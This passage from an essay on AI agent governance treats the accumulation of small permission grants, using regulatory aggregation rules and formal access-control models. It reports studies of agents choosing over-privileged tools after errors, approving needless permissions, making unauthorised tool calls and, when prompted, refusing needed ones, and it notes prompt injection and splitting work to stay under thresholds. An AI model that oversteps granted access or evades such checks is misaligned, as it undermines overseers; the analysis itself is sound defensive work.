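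But Volokh was writing about voters and legislators, and he gives an argument rather than measurements. Unlike most voters, who don't follow gun legislation as part of their job, approvers are expected to check requests. He also accepts that small steps can provoke more resistance than a large one. People who oppose every tax rise might fight harder against ten increases of two percentage points than against one increase from 20% to 40%. A security team that distrusts AI agents could become more stubborn with each request. His explanation fits best where approvers have no strong view and a lot of other work.

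### Agents that choose more power than they need

An agent that requests its own permissions might ask for more than a task requires. In *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026) warn that individually reasonable additions to an agent's standing permissions can accumulate into excessive access. They propose a system of temporary permissions in which splitting a request would give the agent no advantage over making it all at once, but they haven't tested it. They cite an experiment with 544 simulated tasks as evidence that agents choose needlessly powerful tools.

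Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, gave agents six tools for each task, any of which could complete it. Three had limited privileges, and three had more power than the task needed, such as access to more data or the ability to bypass a safeguard. In one task, an agent had to change an employee's manager and could either use the normal personnel system or write directly to the employee database. The limited tools returned temporary errors, such as a lost connection, so the agent had to decide whether to try again. It had five turns. The researchers counted a choice as over-privileged if the agent used a powerful tool before it had tried all the limited ones.

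Six of the eleven models did this in more than 30% of tasks. The highest rate was 64.9%, for the small open model Qwen3-8B, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%. Errors made agents much more likely to choose a powerful tool. GPT-5.2 chose one immediately in 5 tasks, after trying one limited tool in 13, and after trying two in 35.

In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) reran all 544 tasks on eight models in October. The two Qwen models they ran on their own computer made over-privileged choices in 56.6% and 63.4% of tasks when there were errors. When there were no errors, those models used a powerful tool in 8.1% and 6.1% of tasks. Some results differed sharply from the original study. For example, the rate for Llama-3.1-8B was 12.9% in the rerun and 55.9% in the original.

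The rerun also shows that the original measure leaves out many uses of powerful tools. That measure did not count an agent as over-privileged if it tried each limited tool once before turning to a powerful one, even though a second attempt at any limited tool would have worked. Kimi K2.5 made an over-privileged choice in 18.0% of tasks by that measure, but it used a powerful tool at some point in 87.3% of them.

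Labelling each tool with its level of privilege often only delayed the use of powerful tools. With labels, DeepSeek-v3.2 made over-privileged choices 12.9 percentage points less often, but the share of tasks in which it turned to a powerful tool after trying all the limited ones rose by 21.3 points. Labels worked better when combined with an instruction to use the least privilege necessary. With both, Qwen3.5-397B completed 51.1% of tasks using only limited tools, up from 18.8%.

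The agents in both studies already had all six tools, so the results concern how agents use their authority, not how they acquire it. If agents request permissions in the same way, a brief outage could lead an agent to request broad access and keep it long after the outage ends. An approver could guard against this by checking whether the agent had retried its existing tools.

### Agents that answer permission requests

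*"Allow" to Achieve, Over-Privileged Inadvertently* (August 2026) deals more directly with granting permissions. Agents based on four models carried out 67 tasks in five Android apps. At the third step of each task, the researchers inserted a pop-up in which an app asked for a permission. Some requests were necessary, such as a clock app asking to send notifications when the user wanted an alarm. Others weren't, such as the same app asking for the microphone so that the user could stop alarms by voice. Each model did every task four times, with a different pop-up each time, for a total of 1,072 trials.

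The agents allowed between 25.6% (GPT-5) and 69.2% (Gemini) of the unnecessary requests. Their decisions also depended heavily on which app appeared to make the request. During a calendar task, they granted 26 of 32 requests that appeared to come from the calendar app, but none of 32 otherwise identical requests that appeared to come from a music app. Telling the agents to reason through whether a permission was strictly necessary reduced unnecessary approvals to 1.5% or less, but also made them refuse permissions they needed. GPT-5 then allowed only 16.2% of the legitimate requests.

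Each trial had a single artificial pop-up, and the permission went to the app, not to the agent. The paper warns that an agent could silently build up excess permissions over a long session, but the experiment did not test this. The results matter more directly for a company that wants one agent to approve another's requests. That company might replace a busy human approver with an agent that approves requests too readily or blocks legitimate work.

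### Users who check less over time

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people supervised Claude Code as they gained experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions automatically approved all its actions in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% among people with around 10 sessions. A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops. Anthropic attributes the increase to people moving from approving each action to watching the agent and stepping in when necessary. That may be right, but many interruptions were not safety checks. The most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or corrections, and another 17% came from users who found Claude slow, stuck or excessive. Anthropic also notes that experienced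 users may attempt harder tasks, which need more human input.

The rise in automatic approval may have causes other than growing trust. Claude Code asked for approval by default at the time, so some people may have wanted automatic approval from the start but taken a while to set it up. The study was published in February 2026 and covered only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by publication must have averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have been more willing to trust the agent all along.

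Relaxing checks can be reasonable. Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Programmers can usually test code before they release it, but a support team may not discover a mistaken refund until a customer complains, so the team has less reason to relax its checks as quickly.

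None of these studies followed one agent's permissions over months. The tool experiments lasted five turns, the phone trials had one pop-up each, and Anthropic measured how people supervised an agent without tracking what new access it gained. The studies make unplanned accumulation plausible but can't show how often it takes an agent past a review threshold. A company could start to find out by using its own records to list every grant each agent has received since that agent's last full review, with the requester, the approver and the reason.

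### Which tests reach which cases

Applied by analogy, the three tax tests cover the four cases unevenly.

| | Binding-commitment test | Interdependence test | End-result test |
|---|---|---|---|
| One requester splits a request | Rarely, because the requester can avoid making a commitment | Only for pieces that are useless alone | Yes, if there is evidence of the plan |
| Several approvers each see one part | Only if a contract or automatic rule covers the parts | Yes, for parts that are useless alone | Only if someone planned the whole |
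| An agent asks for what its next task needs | Only if a policy grants its requests automatically | Rarely, because each grant has an immediate use | Only if a plan set out the permissions in advance |
| Users relax their checks | No, unless they adopt an automatic rule | No, because each dropped check saves time | No, unless someone planned it |

The end-result test is the best of the three for deliberate splitting. It is also easier to satisfy than the anti-structuring statute, because a reviewer only has to show that the manager planned the series, not that the manager wanted to avoid a review.

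When several approvers each see one part, a reviewer can still use the interdependence test to treat a payment login and the refund tool that needs it as one change. But the reviewer has to know about both grants, so the company would need to pool its departments' records, much as a bank has to count its branches together.

An agent that asks for permissions task by task usually won't trigger any of the three tests. The main exception is when a policy grants its requests automatically. If the company plans to let the support agent obtain any permission worth up to 3 points without asking a person, it should first review everything the agent could obtain that way, as it would for a promotion rule.

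Users who gradually relax their checks are the hardest to catch. If they turn off approvals, each change is a permission grant, which a company can count by comparing the agent's current permissions with its baseline. But they can also leave approvals on and stop reading what they approve. The agent's permissions stay the same on paper, so there is nothing to add up, even under a test that ignores intention. The company would have to look at the approval log, which might show that someone who spent two minutes on each refund in April was spending four seconds by June.

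## Measuring what a set of permissions adds up to

A company can compare an agent's current permissions with its baseline without asking what anyone intended, but it still has to decide how large the difference is. Adding up points for each permission works badly when permissions interact. Issuing refunds without approval (grant 4) and editing payout details (grant 5) score 8 in total, below the threshold of 10, even though together they would let a fraudster redirect a refund.

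Changing the scores wouldn't solve this. If the company raised both to 5, the pair would reach 10 and trigger a full review, but each permission would also score 5 for every other agent. An agent that can edit payout details but can't issue refunds would need a full review as soon as it got any other permission worth 5, even if the two were harmless together.

Some permissions multiply the effect of others. Suppose the support agent can issue 60 refunds an hour, each up to $200, and staff check refunds hourly during the day. The most it could wrongly pay out between checks is 60 × $200 = $12,000. If it runs for eight hours overnight with nobody checking, the most it could wrongly pay out is $96,000. Permission to run overnight (grant 6) scores only 3 points, even though it makes the possible loss eight times as large. The same permission would put no refund money at risk if the agent couldn't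 issue refunds.

Summing points can also overcount. A second tool for reading the same customer accounts would add another 2 points, although the agent could learn nothing new from it.

### Effective authority as a set of outcomes

The company could list what the agent can bring about instead of using a number. Let P be a set of permissions and R(P) the set of outcomes an agent can reach with them, including by combining them. R(P) is the agent's effective authority.

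To compute it, the company writes rules of the form "an agent that can do everything in S can also do t". It starts with the permissions themselves, applies every rule whose conditions they meet, adds the results and repeats until nothing new appears:

R₀ = P

Rᵢ₊₁ = Rᵢ ∪ {t : some rule S → t has S ⊆ Rᵢ}

This calculation comes from *Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026), which applies it to the capabilities of AI agents. Using it to decide when permission grants need a full review goes beyond that application.

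New permissions never shrink the set, so R(P ∪ Q) contains everything in R(P) and R(Q). It can also contain outcomes found in neither. If P is grant 4 and Q is grant 5:

- R(P) includes refunding up to $200 to the account on file.
- R(Q) includes changing the account on file.
- R(P ∪ Q) includes both of these, and also refunding up to $200 to an account that a fraudster chose.

Spera proves that two agents can together reach a forbidden outcome that neither can reach alone. The smallest example needs three capabilities and one rule with two conditions. Spera acknowledges that security researchers have studied such combinations for decades. In Amazon's cloud, for instance, one permission lets a user pass a role to a service and another lets them start servers. A user with both might start a server with elevated access, according to *Scalable Privilege Analysis for Multi-Cloud Big Data Platforms*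 (2025).

Spera also examined 900 sequences of tool use from public benchmarks and found that 42.6% contained a step that depended on several others jointly. Joint dependencies therefore seem common in agents' work, but Spera did not measure how many are dangerous.

The next table applies the method to the support agent, which has been able to read customers' tickets since 1 March. It lists outcomes that need more than one permission.

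| Date | Points so far | New outcome from combining permissions |
|---|---|---|
| 10 March | 2 | None that matters, because staff still check every reply |
| 2 April | 5 | Send one customer's account details to another person, with nobody checking |
| 20 April | 8 | None that matters, because staff approve every refund |
| 15 May | 12 | Pay an undeserved refund after reading a misleading ticket |
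| 8 June | 16 | Send a refund to an account a fraudster chose |
| 1 July | 19 | Do that repeatedly overnight before anyone notices |

The last outcome takes two rounds of the calculation. Grants 4 and 5 first produce "send a refund to a chosen account". That outcome and grant 6 then produce the overnight version.

The company also needs a list, F, of outcomes serious enough to require a full review. In the version of the end-result test that ignores intention, it could replace the points total with this condition:

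(R(current permissions) ∖ R(baseline permissions)) ∩ F ≠ ∅

In words, a full review is due when the agent can reach a serious outcome that it could not reach at the baseline. Ten minor permissions would no longer trigger a review unless they made something serious possible. If F includes leaking account details, the review is due on 2 April, when the agent has only 5 points. Under the points total, the review is due on 15 May, before the agent can edit payout details. If the company reset the total to zero after that review, grants 5 and 6 would add only 7 points, and nobody would have to examine the most dangerous combination.

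Amounts still need a cut-off. If F includes "issue refunds above $500 without approval", a team could raise the limit to $499 without triggering a review.

### When permissions can change themselves

The calculation works because the list of possible permissions and outcomes is fixed. But some agents can create accounts, start other agents or pass on their own access. For these agents, a reviewer has to consider which permissions the agent might acquire later, as well as what it can do with those it has.

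In *Protection in Operating Systems*, Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976) studied this question using a table called an access matrix. Each row represents a user or program, each column represents something it might use, and each cell lists the rights that user or program has over that thing. Commands change the table. For example, one might let a file's owner give someone else the right to read it. A right "leaks" if a command enters it in a cell that did not already contain it. The problem is to decide whether any sequence of commands, starting from a given table, could leak a particular right.

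They proved that no algorithm can decide this for every system. The proof constructs commands that imitate a Turing machine, a simple mathematical model of a computer. Rights in the table represent the contents of the machine's memory, and one particular right leaks exactly when the machine reaches its final state. Because no algorithm can always predict whether a Turing machine will reach that state, none can always predict whether a right will leak.

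The question can still be answered for particular systems, despite the theorem. Harrison and colleagues gave an algorithm for systems in which each command makes only one change, though they admitted such systems are not very realistic. (Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, later found two errors in the Harrison paper, one of them in a proof about how hard this special case is.) If commands cannot create new users or objects, an algorithm can always find the answer, but it may take impractically long. Spera's calculation is much faster because it also assumes that an agent never loses a capability, so the reachable set only grows until there is nothing left to add.

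A file's owner can always share the file, so a test that includes the owner will always find a leak. The 1976 paper therefore suggests leaving out people whom the reviewer trusts not to misuse their rights. For the support agent, the company might leave out the managers who approve new permissions, but it should include them if they tend to approve requests without much checking.

### The take-grant model

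A more restricted model gives a fast answer. Lipton and Snyder (1977), in *A linear time algorithm for deciding subject security*, found an algorithm whose running time grows only in proportion to the size of the system. Their approach became known as the take-grant model. It represents users, programs and files as points in a graph, with arrows for the rights one has over another. Bishop, in *Theft of Information in the Take-Grant Protection Model*, sets out its four rules for changing rights:

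- **Take:** if A has a "take" right over B, A can acquire any right B has.
- **Grant:** if A has a "grant" right over B, A can give B any right A has.
- **Create:** A can create a new point and have any rights over it.
- **Remove:** A can give up its rights over something.

Suppose the support agent runs overnight through the company's job scheduler, and the finance team uses the same scheduler to pay suppliers. If the agent can use any login stored there, part of the graph looks like this:

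support agent —take→ job scheduler —pay→ supplier payments

Under the take rule, the agent can add an arrow of its own:

support agent —pay→ supplier payments

So a permission that scored 3 points because it seemed only to extend the agent's hours could also let it pay suppliers. The algorithm finds these indirect routes by checking whether anyone has the right in question and whether a suitable chain of take and grant arrows connects that holder to the agent.

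Bishop explains that if two active parties cooperate, rights can pass between them in either direction along a take or grant arrow. So if the finance team's agent can grant access to the support agent, a reviewer should consider that access could also flow from support to finance.

The model has separate rules for information, which can spread without anyone gaining a right. A customer may have no right to read someone else's account, but the support agent can read it and write to the customer. From 2 April, the agent could leak account details this way.

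The danger of grants 4 and 5 comes from using the two rights together. The rules for acquiring rights would not reveal it, because the agent already has both. A reviewer needs the take-grant model to find which rights an agent could acquire, and rules like Spera's to find what it could then do.

### Agents that influence other agents

*A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) starts from two risks that reviewing permissions one at a time can miss. An agent with no access to sensitive data may be able to approve another agent's access to it. If an agent can influence other agents, its reach may also depend on what they can do.

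Parisel arranges a company's resources in a tree, with the whole company at the top, then divisions, departments and individual resources. The distance between two actions depends on the smallest branch that contains both resources:

d = F × 2^−(2D + 1)

Here D is the depth of that branch, counted from 0 for the whole company, and F is a sensitivity factor between 1 and 2 (unrelated to the list F above). Each extra level of shared branch divides the distance by four before the sensitivity factor applies.

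One agent can influence another if it writes to something the other reads, or if they can communicate directly. The model includes this influence only if their actions span a minimum distance, which the company chooses. An agent's "effective autonomy" includes its own actions and those of every agent it can influence, directly or through others.

The model flags a pair of agents if one can approve access for the other and either one influences the other. It also flags influence between parts of the company that are supposed to stay separate.

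Parisel illustrates the method with ten invented agents and reports no experiment. In one case, an agent that requests access to a release writes evidence for the agent that decides whether to allow it. Each agent has a maximum distance of about 0.22, well within the individual limit of 0.5. The model still flags the pair because the requesting agent can influence the decision.

It would probably miss the support agent's most dangerous combination, because refunds and payout details are likely to belong to the same department. If their smallest shared branch is three levels down, the distance between them is at most 2 × 1/128, or about 0.016. Parisel acknowledges that the distance does not depend on what an action does, and that covering financial loss would need more labels.

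### Judging actions in sequence

Even if an agent has a dangerous combination of permissions, the company can try to stop it from using them in a dangerous order. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) proposes checking each action just before it happens. A policy takes in the agent's identity, the steps so far in its task, the proposed action and shared records about other agents. It returns a number between 0 and 1, meant to be the probability that the action breaks a rule. Ordinary access control is a special case that uses only the agent's identity and the type of action.

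Their main example is an agent that reads a database and then sends an external email. Each step may be harmless on its own, but together they could leak data. A similar policy could block the support agent from issuing an unapproved refund just after changing that customer's payout details, while letting it keep both permissions for ordinary work.

This policy doesn't catch an agent that changes the details in one task and issues the refund in another, because the policy checks only the steps so far in the current task. To catch this, the company would have to save the change in its shared records and have the policy check them.

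Several policies can apply to one action. The paper combines their scores π₁, π₂, … as

v = 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂)…

If 20 policies each return 0.05, the combined score is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 0.64. An action might therefore be blocked even though each policy's score is low. Kaptein and colleagues recommend logging a new policy's scores for a while before using them to block actions.

The paper describes a system from Kyvvu, where Kaptein and Khan work, but reports no experimental results. The system's scores measure how serious a concern is and are not yet calibrated as probabilities. The paper also warns that an agent with long-term memory could learn to reach a prohibited result by deliberately splitting the work into steps that each stay below the threshold.

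*ToolGuardian* (2026) tested a system that checks combinations of actions. The paper compared formal rules with a simpler program and a language model in 20 scenarios, including some in which each action was plausible but the sequence was unsafe. The tests were about whether to allow actions, so they don't show how well a company could use such rules to decide which permissions need a full review.

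### Three practical measures

A company could use a points total, a list of forbidden combinations or a computed reachable set.

| Measure | Main cost | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Points total | Agreeing on a score for each permission | Misses dangerous combinations and counts harmless permissions |
| List of forbidden combinations | Expert time to write and update the list | Misses combinations that nobody thought of |
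| Computed reachable set | Mapping permissions and the rules that connect them | Misses outcomes when a rule is absent or out of date, and includes outcomes that are possible but unlikely |

*Separation of duties* is the principle that no one person should both propose and approve a sensitive operation. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) describes it as centuries older than computing. The company could apply the same idea to the support agent by forbidding any one agent from both editing payout details and issuing refunds.

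Splitting the permissions between two agents may not be enough. If one agent edits payout details whenever the other asks, the pair can still do what the company forbade either agent to do alone. The paper cites a similar warning that separation of duties fails when agents can route approvals through one another. The company therefore has to apply its list to groups of connected agents.

*Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) gives a modern example of a forbidden combination, based on the programmer Simon Willison's "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. An attacker can hide instructions in the untrusted content that make the agent send out the private data. In the paper's invented company, an agent that can read the database may not also send external email, so the system removes the email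 permission. The support agent completes the trifecta on 2 April, when it can read tickets and accounts and send replies without approval.

Short lists are cheap to check, but a complete list can become very long. Suppose a forbidden outcome needs ten ingredients and either of two permissions can supply each one. There are then 2¹⁰ = 1,024 minimal combinations to list. (Spera describes even the task of testing whether one combination is minimal as computationally hard. By the paper's own definition, though, a reviewer can do this quickly by checking that the combination is unsafe and that removing any one permission makes it safe.)

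The company can compute the set without listing every combination. The time this takes grows roughly with n + mk, where n is the number of capabilities, m the number of rules and k the most conditions in any rule. With 1,000 capabilities and 5,000 rules of up to four conditions, that is about 21,000 basic steps, which a computer can finish almost instantly. *Capability Safety as Datalog* (Spera, 2026) also shows how to update a wider map of what an agent could safely acquire without recalculating all of it after every change.

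Writing correct rules takes most of the work. *TAC* (2023), a study of how users gain unauthorised permissions in cloud systems, identified five categories of the problem and found gaps in every existing detector's coverage. A company that computes R(P) from incomplete rules could get a precise but wrong answer.

Rules also go out of date. *SchemaCaps* (2026) warns that a tool update can widen an agent's authority without anyone granting a new permission. For example, a supplier might add an optional "destination account" field to the refund tool. Grant 4 alone would then let the agent send money to an account of its choice. *SchemaCaps* proposes assuming that every field carries authority until the company has classified it.

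For one agent with a dozen permissions, a reviewer can work out the important combinations by hand. Computing them makes more sense when a company has many agents that share accounts or pass work to each other. Either way, the company could keep the points total as a quick first screen, as long as it still checks low-scoring requests for dangerous combinations.

### When nobody can list what an agent might do

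One objection is that nobody can list everything a language-model agent might try. The agent can phrase a request in endless ways, and if it can write code, it can attempt things its developers never considered.

But the company doesn't need to list every attempt. *Lingering Authority* (2026) distinguishes what an agent can request from what it can execute. The support agent could ask for a $1 million refund in many ways, but a payment system that enforces a $200 limit would reject every request. A reviewer can therefore start from what the agent's credentials allow.

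*Authority Is Not a String* (2026) builds an agent system on this principle. Every action must match a permission from a trusted source, and an agent cannot give a sub-agent more authority than it has itself. A malicious message might change what an agent asks for, but it cannot expand the agent's permissions.

This works only if software enforces the limit. *Subjects, Not Authors* (2026) cites tests in which agents that were only told their limits made unauthorised tool calls at rates of 48.5% to 68.5%. Listing the allowed tools in the prompt reduced the rates to 4.0% to 37.0%. When a separate program removed forbidden tools before the agent could see them, the rate was zero.

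A credential can still be too broad to limit an agent much. If an agent can run any code from an administrator's account, R(P) includes almost anything that account can do. The agent may also be able to write code that bypasses the company's checks. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes one remedy, in which an intermediary holds the credentials and carries out only operations that match a valid grant. The reviewer can then examine a few permitted operations instead of everything the account can do.

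An agent may also misuse its authority on behalf of someone who has less, which security researchers call the *confused deputy* problem. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) proposes limiting an agent to the permissions that everyone in the chain of requests has. The support agent could then edit only the payout details of the customer who wrote in, even though its own permission covers every customer. This wouldn't stop a fraudster whom the company had mistaken for that customer.

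An agent can persuade people to do things that its own credentials don't allow. For example, an agent that can only send email might convince an employee to issue a refund. A reviewer could account for this by including the permissions of people who routinely act on the agent's messages without checking them, such as a clerk who pays every refund the agent recommends. This would be more useful than including everyone who reads the messages, which in most companies would make almost every outcome count as reachable.

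## Look-back periods, baselines and running totals

After choosing how to measure an agent's permissions, a company must still decide which grants to count together. Regulators of factories, mergers and medical devices face a similar choice, and they often add small changes together regardless of intent. The bank rule on cash deposits totals them over a single day. Other rules cover changes made over several years, or since a regulator last examined the whole. Each rule has official standing only in its own field, so applying it to AI agents is an analogy.

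### When changes to a plant are one project

Under the US Clean Air Act, the owner of a large factory or power station needs a permit before making a change that would significantly increase its emissions. For several common pollutants, the threshold is 40 tons a year. Under the permit programme, known as New Source Review, an owner in an area where the air meets national standards has to use the best available pollution controls, show that the change won't push pollution above those standards and go through a public hearing. An owner who wants to add 60 tons a year could try to avoid these requirements by presenting the work as two changes of 30 tons each.

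The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) therefore combines changes that are "substantially related". The agency explained in *Prevention of Significant Deterioration (PSD) and Nonattainment New Source Review (NSR)* (2009) that the link can be technical or economic. For example, fitting new burners to a boiler and modifying its air supply so that they work properly is one project. So is installing a heater to make a new product and a tank to hold it. Two changes can also be related if one could operate without the other but would be much less useful, although they would be separate under the interdependence test.

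Two changes aren't necessarily related because they happen at the same plant. In EPA's example of a car factory, a larger drying oven is related to the expansion of the painting line that made it necessary. New boiler-house equipment installed to drive a steam pump elsewhere probably isn't related to the expansion, even if the boiler also heats air for the painting line.

EPA also rejected a shared general purpose as a reason to combine changes. In 1993 it had written that projects at a 3M research site in Minnesota could not be presumed independent, given the site's "overall basic purpose" of supporting research. By 2009 it worried that this reasoning would connect almost any two investments at a plant, since both help the owner make a profit.

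Timing alone doesn't connect changes either. Plants often do unrelated work during the same annual shutdown because it is cheaper to stop production once. EPA treats closeness in time as a reason to investigate. Officials may presume, in the owner's favour, that changes approved three or more years apart are separate, because they usually belong to different planning and budget cycles. Evidence such as a plan to upgrade a plant in phases in 2009 and 2013 can overturn the presumption. For changes less than three years apart, there is no presumption either way.

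A reviewer who applied this test to the support agent would probably combine grants 1, 3 and 4, because a refund tool is much less useful to an agent that can't read customer accounts. Those grants total 9 points. Grant 5 is harder to judge. Refunds fail when a customer's bank account has closed, so being able to edit payout details makes the refund tool more useful, but perhaps not by much. If the reviewer includes grant 5, the total reaches 13 on 8 June and a full review is due.

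### Why EPA gave up on a bright line

EPA had proposed a firmer test in 2006, a regulation that would combine changes if they depended on each other to be technically or economically viable. Many commenters objected that its definitions would join independent changes and separate dependent ones. A power company called it "virtually impossible" to write an easy test of economic dependence for plants where most processes are somewhat connected. EPA largely agreed, and in 2009 it left the existing regulation unchanged and announced "substantially related" as its interpretation.

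That interpretation took almost ten years to come into force. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, challenged it, and EPA suspended it and proposed revoking it in 2010. The agency reaffirmed it in *Prevention of Significant Deterioration (PSD) and Nonattainment New Source Review (NNSR)* (2018). State and local agencies issue most of the permits, and agencies with their own approved programmes don't have to follow the interpretation.

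In 2024 EPA proposed writing the test into its regulations after all, then withdrew the proposal in July 2025. The withdrawal notice, EPA's *Prevention of Significant Deterioration (PSD) and Nonattainment New Source Review (NNSR)* (2025), gives two main reasons. The proposal had not defined "substantially related", so agencies might apply it differently. EPA also had no examples of past permits that had wrongly combined or separated changes.

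The lack of examples is weak evidence that the problem is rare. An owner who successfully splits a project leaves a set of small permits that look normal. EPA's policy also grew out of investigations into owners suspected of avoiding review. The worry about inconsistency is better founded, though it matters less inside a company, where one team can make all the decisions.

### A five-year total that cannot trigger a review

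Combining related changes is only the first step. In the second, the owner also counts other increases and decreases at the plant from five years before construction begins until the new emissions start, whether or not they are related to the project. The regulation, in eCFR's *Prevention of significant deterioration of air quality* (2026), requires a project to pass the threshold at both steps. If p is the increase from the project, N the net total of the other changes and T the threshold, the owner needs a full permit only if

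p ≥ T and p + N ≥ T.

The second step can therefore exempt a project from needing a full permit, but can never impose that requirement. An owner who adds 50 tons of emissions and has recently closed equipment that emitted 20 has a net increase of 30, and needs no full permit. An owner who makes four unrelated changes of 30 tons each never reaches the second step, although the plant now emits 120 tons more. Each change may still need a lesser permit from the state.

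This once caused confusion. An internal EPA memo acknowledges that the introduction to the regulations implied that small changes would add up until they triggered a review, but says the agency had maintained since 1981 that they do not. Texaco relied on that position in 1982 when it planned a new unit at its refinery in Anacortes, Washington. Johnston (1982), in *Accumulations of Emissions*, reported that a member of EPA's headquarters staff agreed with the company. EPA's *Review of De Minimis Emissions* (1988) confirms that small increases within five years do not trigger this review even if their total reaches the threshold.

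A company that applied the same two steps to permissions would have the same gap. On 15 May the support agent's four grants total 12 points, but the related grants total only 9. The company would not reach the second step, so the total of 12 would have no effect.

### A total that can

Congress set a stricter rule for areas with serious smog, where a large plant needs a full permit if its net increase over five years exceeds 25 tons, even if the latest change is small. EPA's *Interim guidance on New Source Review (NSR) Questions Raised in Letters* (1992) gives an example in which a 10-ton change follows others with a net total of 46 tons. The sum is 56 tons, so the owner needs a full permit for a change that would be far too small to require one elsewhere.

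The Texas officials worried about having to do this calculation for every new valve or pump. EPA agreed that a change below 5 tons would not require the calculation if the plant's total since November 1992 had not passed 25 tons. But owners still had to record small changes, including those of 1 ton or less. EPA suggested that owners certify their totals with each application, and that the state check them against the plants' annual emissions statements.

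A company could handle permissions in much the same way. Each request would include the agent's running total, and the security team would occasionally check that total against the permissions the agent actually has. A 2-point grant could go through on routine sign-off but would still add to the total, and a full review would be due when the total reached 10.

### What resets the count

Under EPA's regulation, a change drops out of later totals if officials have relied on it in issuing a full permit that is still in effect. EPA's *Use of Netting Credits* (1989) explains that increases and decreases used to avoid a permit stay in later calculations until they are too old or officials rely on them in issuing a major permit. This suggests that routine approval of a permission should never reset the count.

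The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) takes a similar approach to medical devices. Many devices need its clearance before sale, but manufacturers can make minor changes without seeking clearance again. In its non-binding 2017 guidance on changes to existing devices, the FDA advises manufacturers to compare the changed device with the most recently cleared version, not the last version they sold. Otherwise a manufacturer could transform a device without new clearance through a series of changes that each looked minor compared with the previous version.

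Even a full review may not justify clearing everything. In the Texas example, the permit for the 10-ton change left two older increases, of 25 and 10 tons, in the total. After a decrease of 5 tons, the owner wanted to add another 15. The sum was

15 − 5 + 10 + 25 = 45,

so the owner needed a second full permit. Without the two older increases the sum would have been 10.

Suppose the company holds a full review of the support agent on 15 May but examines only the refund permissions, grants 3 and 4. If the review clears only those, grants 1 and 2 still count for 5 points. The total rises to 9 on 8 June and 12 on 1 July, when the company must hold another full review. If the first review had cleared all four grants, the total on 1 July would have been 7, even though nobody had examined whether the agent should read accounts or send its own replies.

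The regulation also lets owners of existing equipment compare its past emissions with what they expect it to emit, but new equipment has no track record, so it counts at its maximum capacity. A limit on operating hours lowers that capacity only if regulators can enforce it. By analogy, a company should score a new refund tool on the largest refund the payment system allows, even if the team expects the agent to issue only small ones.

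### Choosing what to link, and for how long

A company that sells shares or bonds in the United States has to register the offering with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) unless an exemption applies. It might avoid registration by dividing one large offering into smaller exempt ones. The SEC used to weigh five factors in deciding whether to treat such offerings as one: whether they were part of a single financing plan, involved the same class of securities, took place at about the same time, brought in the same kind of payment and had the same general purpose. Under a safe harbour in the SEC's Rule 152, in effect since March 2021, offerings more than 30 days apart usually count as separate unless they are part of a plan to evade registration.

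The SEC measures the 30 days from the end of one offering to the start of the next. A look-back period works differently, and the difference matters for the support agent, whose grants are 18 to 25 days apart. A 30-day look-back never reaches the threshold. If the company instead treated a series as continuing until 30 days passed without a new grant, all six grants would belong to it, and the total would reach 12 on 15 May. (The SEC does not go that far. Offerings less than 30 days apart lose the automatic protection, but may still be separate.)

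Merger rules differ on whose deals they add up. Article 5(2) of the EU's 2004 Merger Regulation treats transactions between the same parties within two years as a single merger that takes place on the date of the last one, which brings the earlier purchases into the review. This rule doesn't cover a company that buys ten small rivals from ten different owners. Australia's compulsory notification system, which began on 1 January 2026, adds up a buyer's acquisitions over three years, whoever the sellers were, if the businesses offer the same or competing products.

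For permission grants, the approver takes the seller's place. Suppose the head of support approved grants 1, 2 and 5, finance approved 3 and 4, and IT approved 6. If the company totals each approver's grants separately, as the EU rule would suggest, the totals are 9, 7 and 3, and no full review is due. If it totals grants of similar kinds of authority, whoever approved them, as in the Australian approach, the three grants that concern money reach 11 points on 8 June.

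### The same six grants under four counts

The next table shows the support agent's total on the day of each grant, assuming that no full review interrupts the series.

| Date | Past 30 days | Past 60 days | Since the last full review | Since the last approval of any kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 March | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 April | 5 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| 20 April | 6 | 8 | 8 | 3 |
| 15 May | 7 | 10 | 12 | 4 |
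| 8 June | 8 | 11 | 16 | 4 |
| 1 July | 7 | 11 | 19 | 3 |

With a 30-day look-back, the total peaks at 8 and the company never holds a full review. With a 60-day look-back, the total reaches exactly 10 on 15 May, after the first grant has dropped out of the period. If the company counts from the full review on 1 March, the total that day is 12. If every routine approval resets the baseline, no change exceeds 4 points, and the company is again judging each grant alone.

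These totals still miss dangerous combinations, which the company has to check separately.

### Waiting out the period

The team could get around the 60-day look-back by delaying some grants. If it moves grant 4 from 15 May to 2 June, grant 2 drops out of the look-back period and the total is 7. If it then makes grant 5 on 20 June and grant 6 on 2 August, the totals are 8 and 7. The agent gets all six permissions about a month later than it otherwise would, and the company never holds a full review.

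A longer period would make it harder to avoid review by waiting, but it would be better to count every permission granted since the last full review that is still in force. EPA bases its three-year presumption on the idea that changes so far apart probably belong to different plans. That may help a reviewer decide whether two grants are related, but it doesn't make an old permission any less powerful. On 2 August the agent can still read customer accounts, whether it gained that access in March or the day before.

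### Trading one permission for another

A team can also lower its total by withdrawing a permission. Withdrawing automatic replies, for example, would lower the total enough to add grant 4 without a full review. This is fair if the agent really has less authority, but the two permissions carry different risks. Having staff check the agent's messages does little to prevent a wrong refund.

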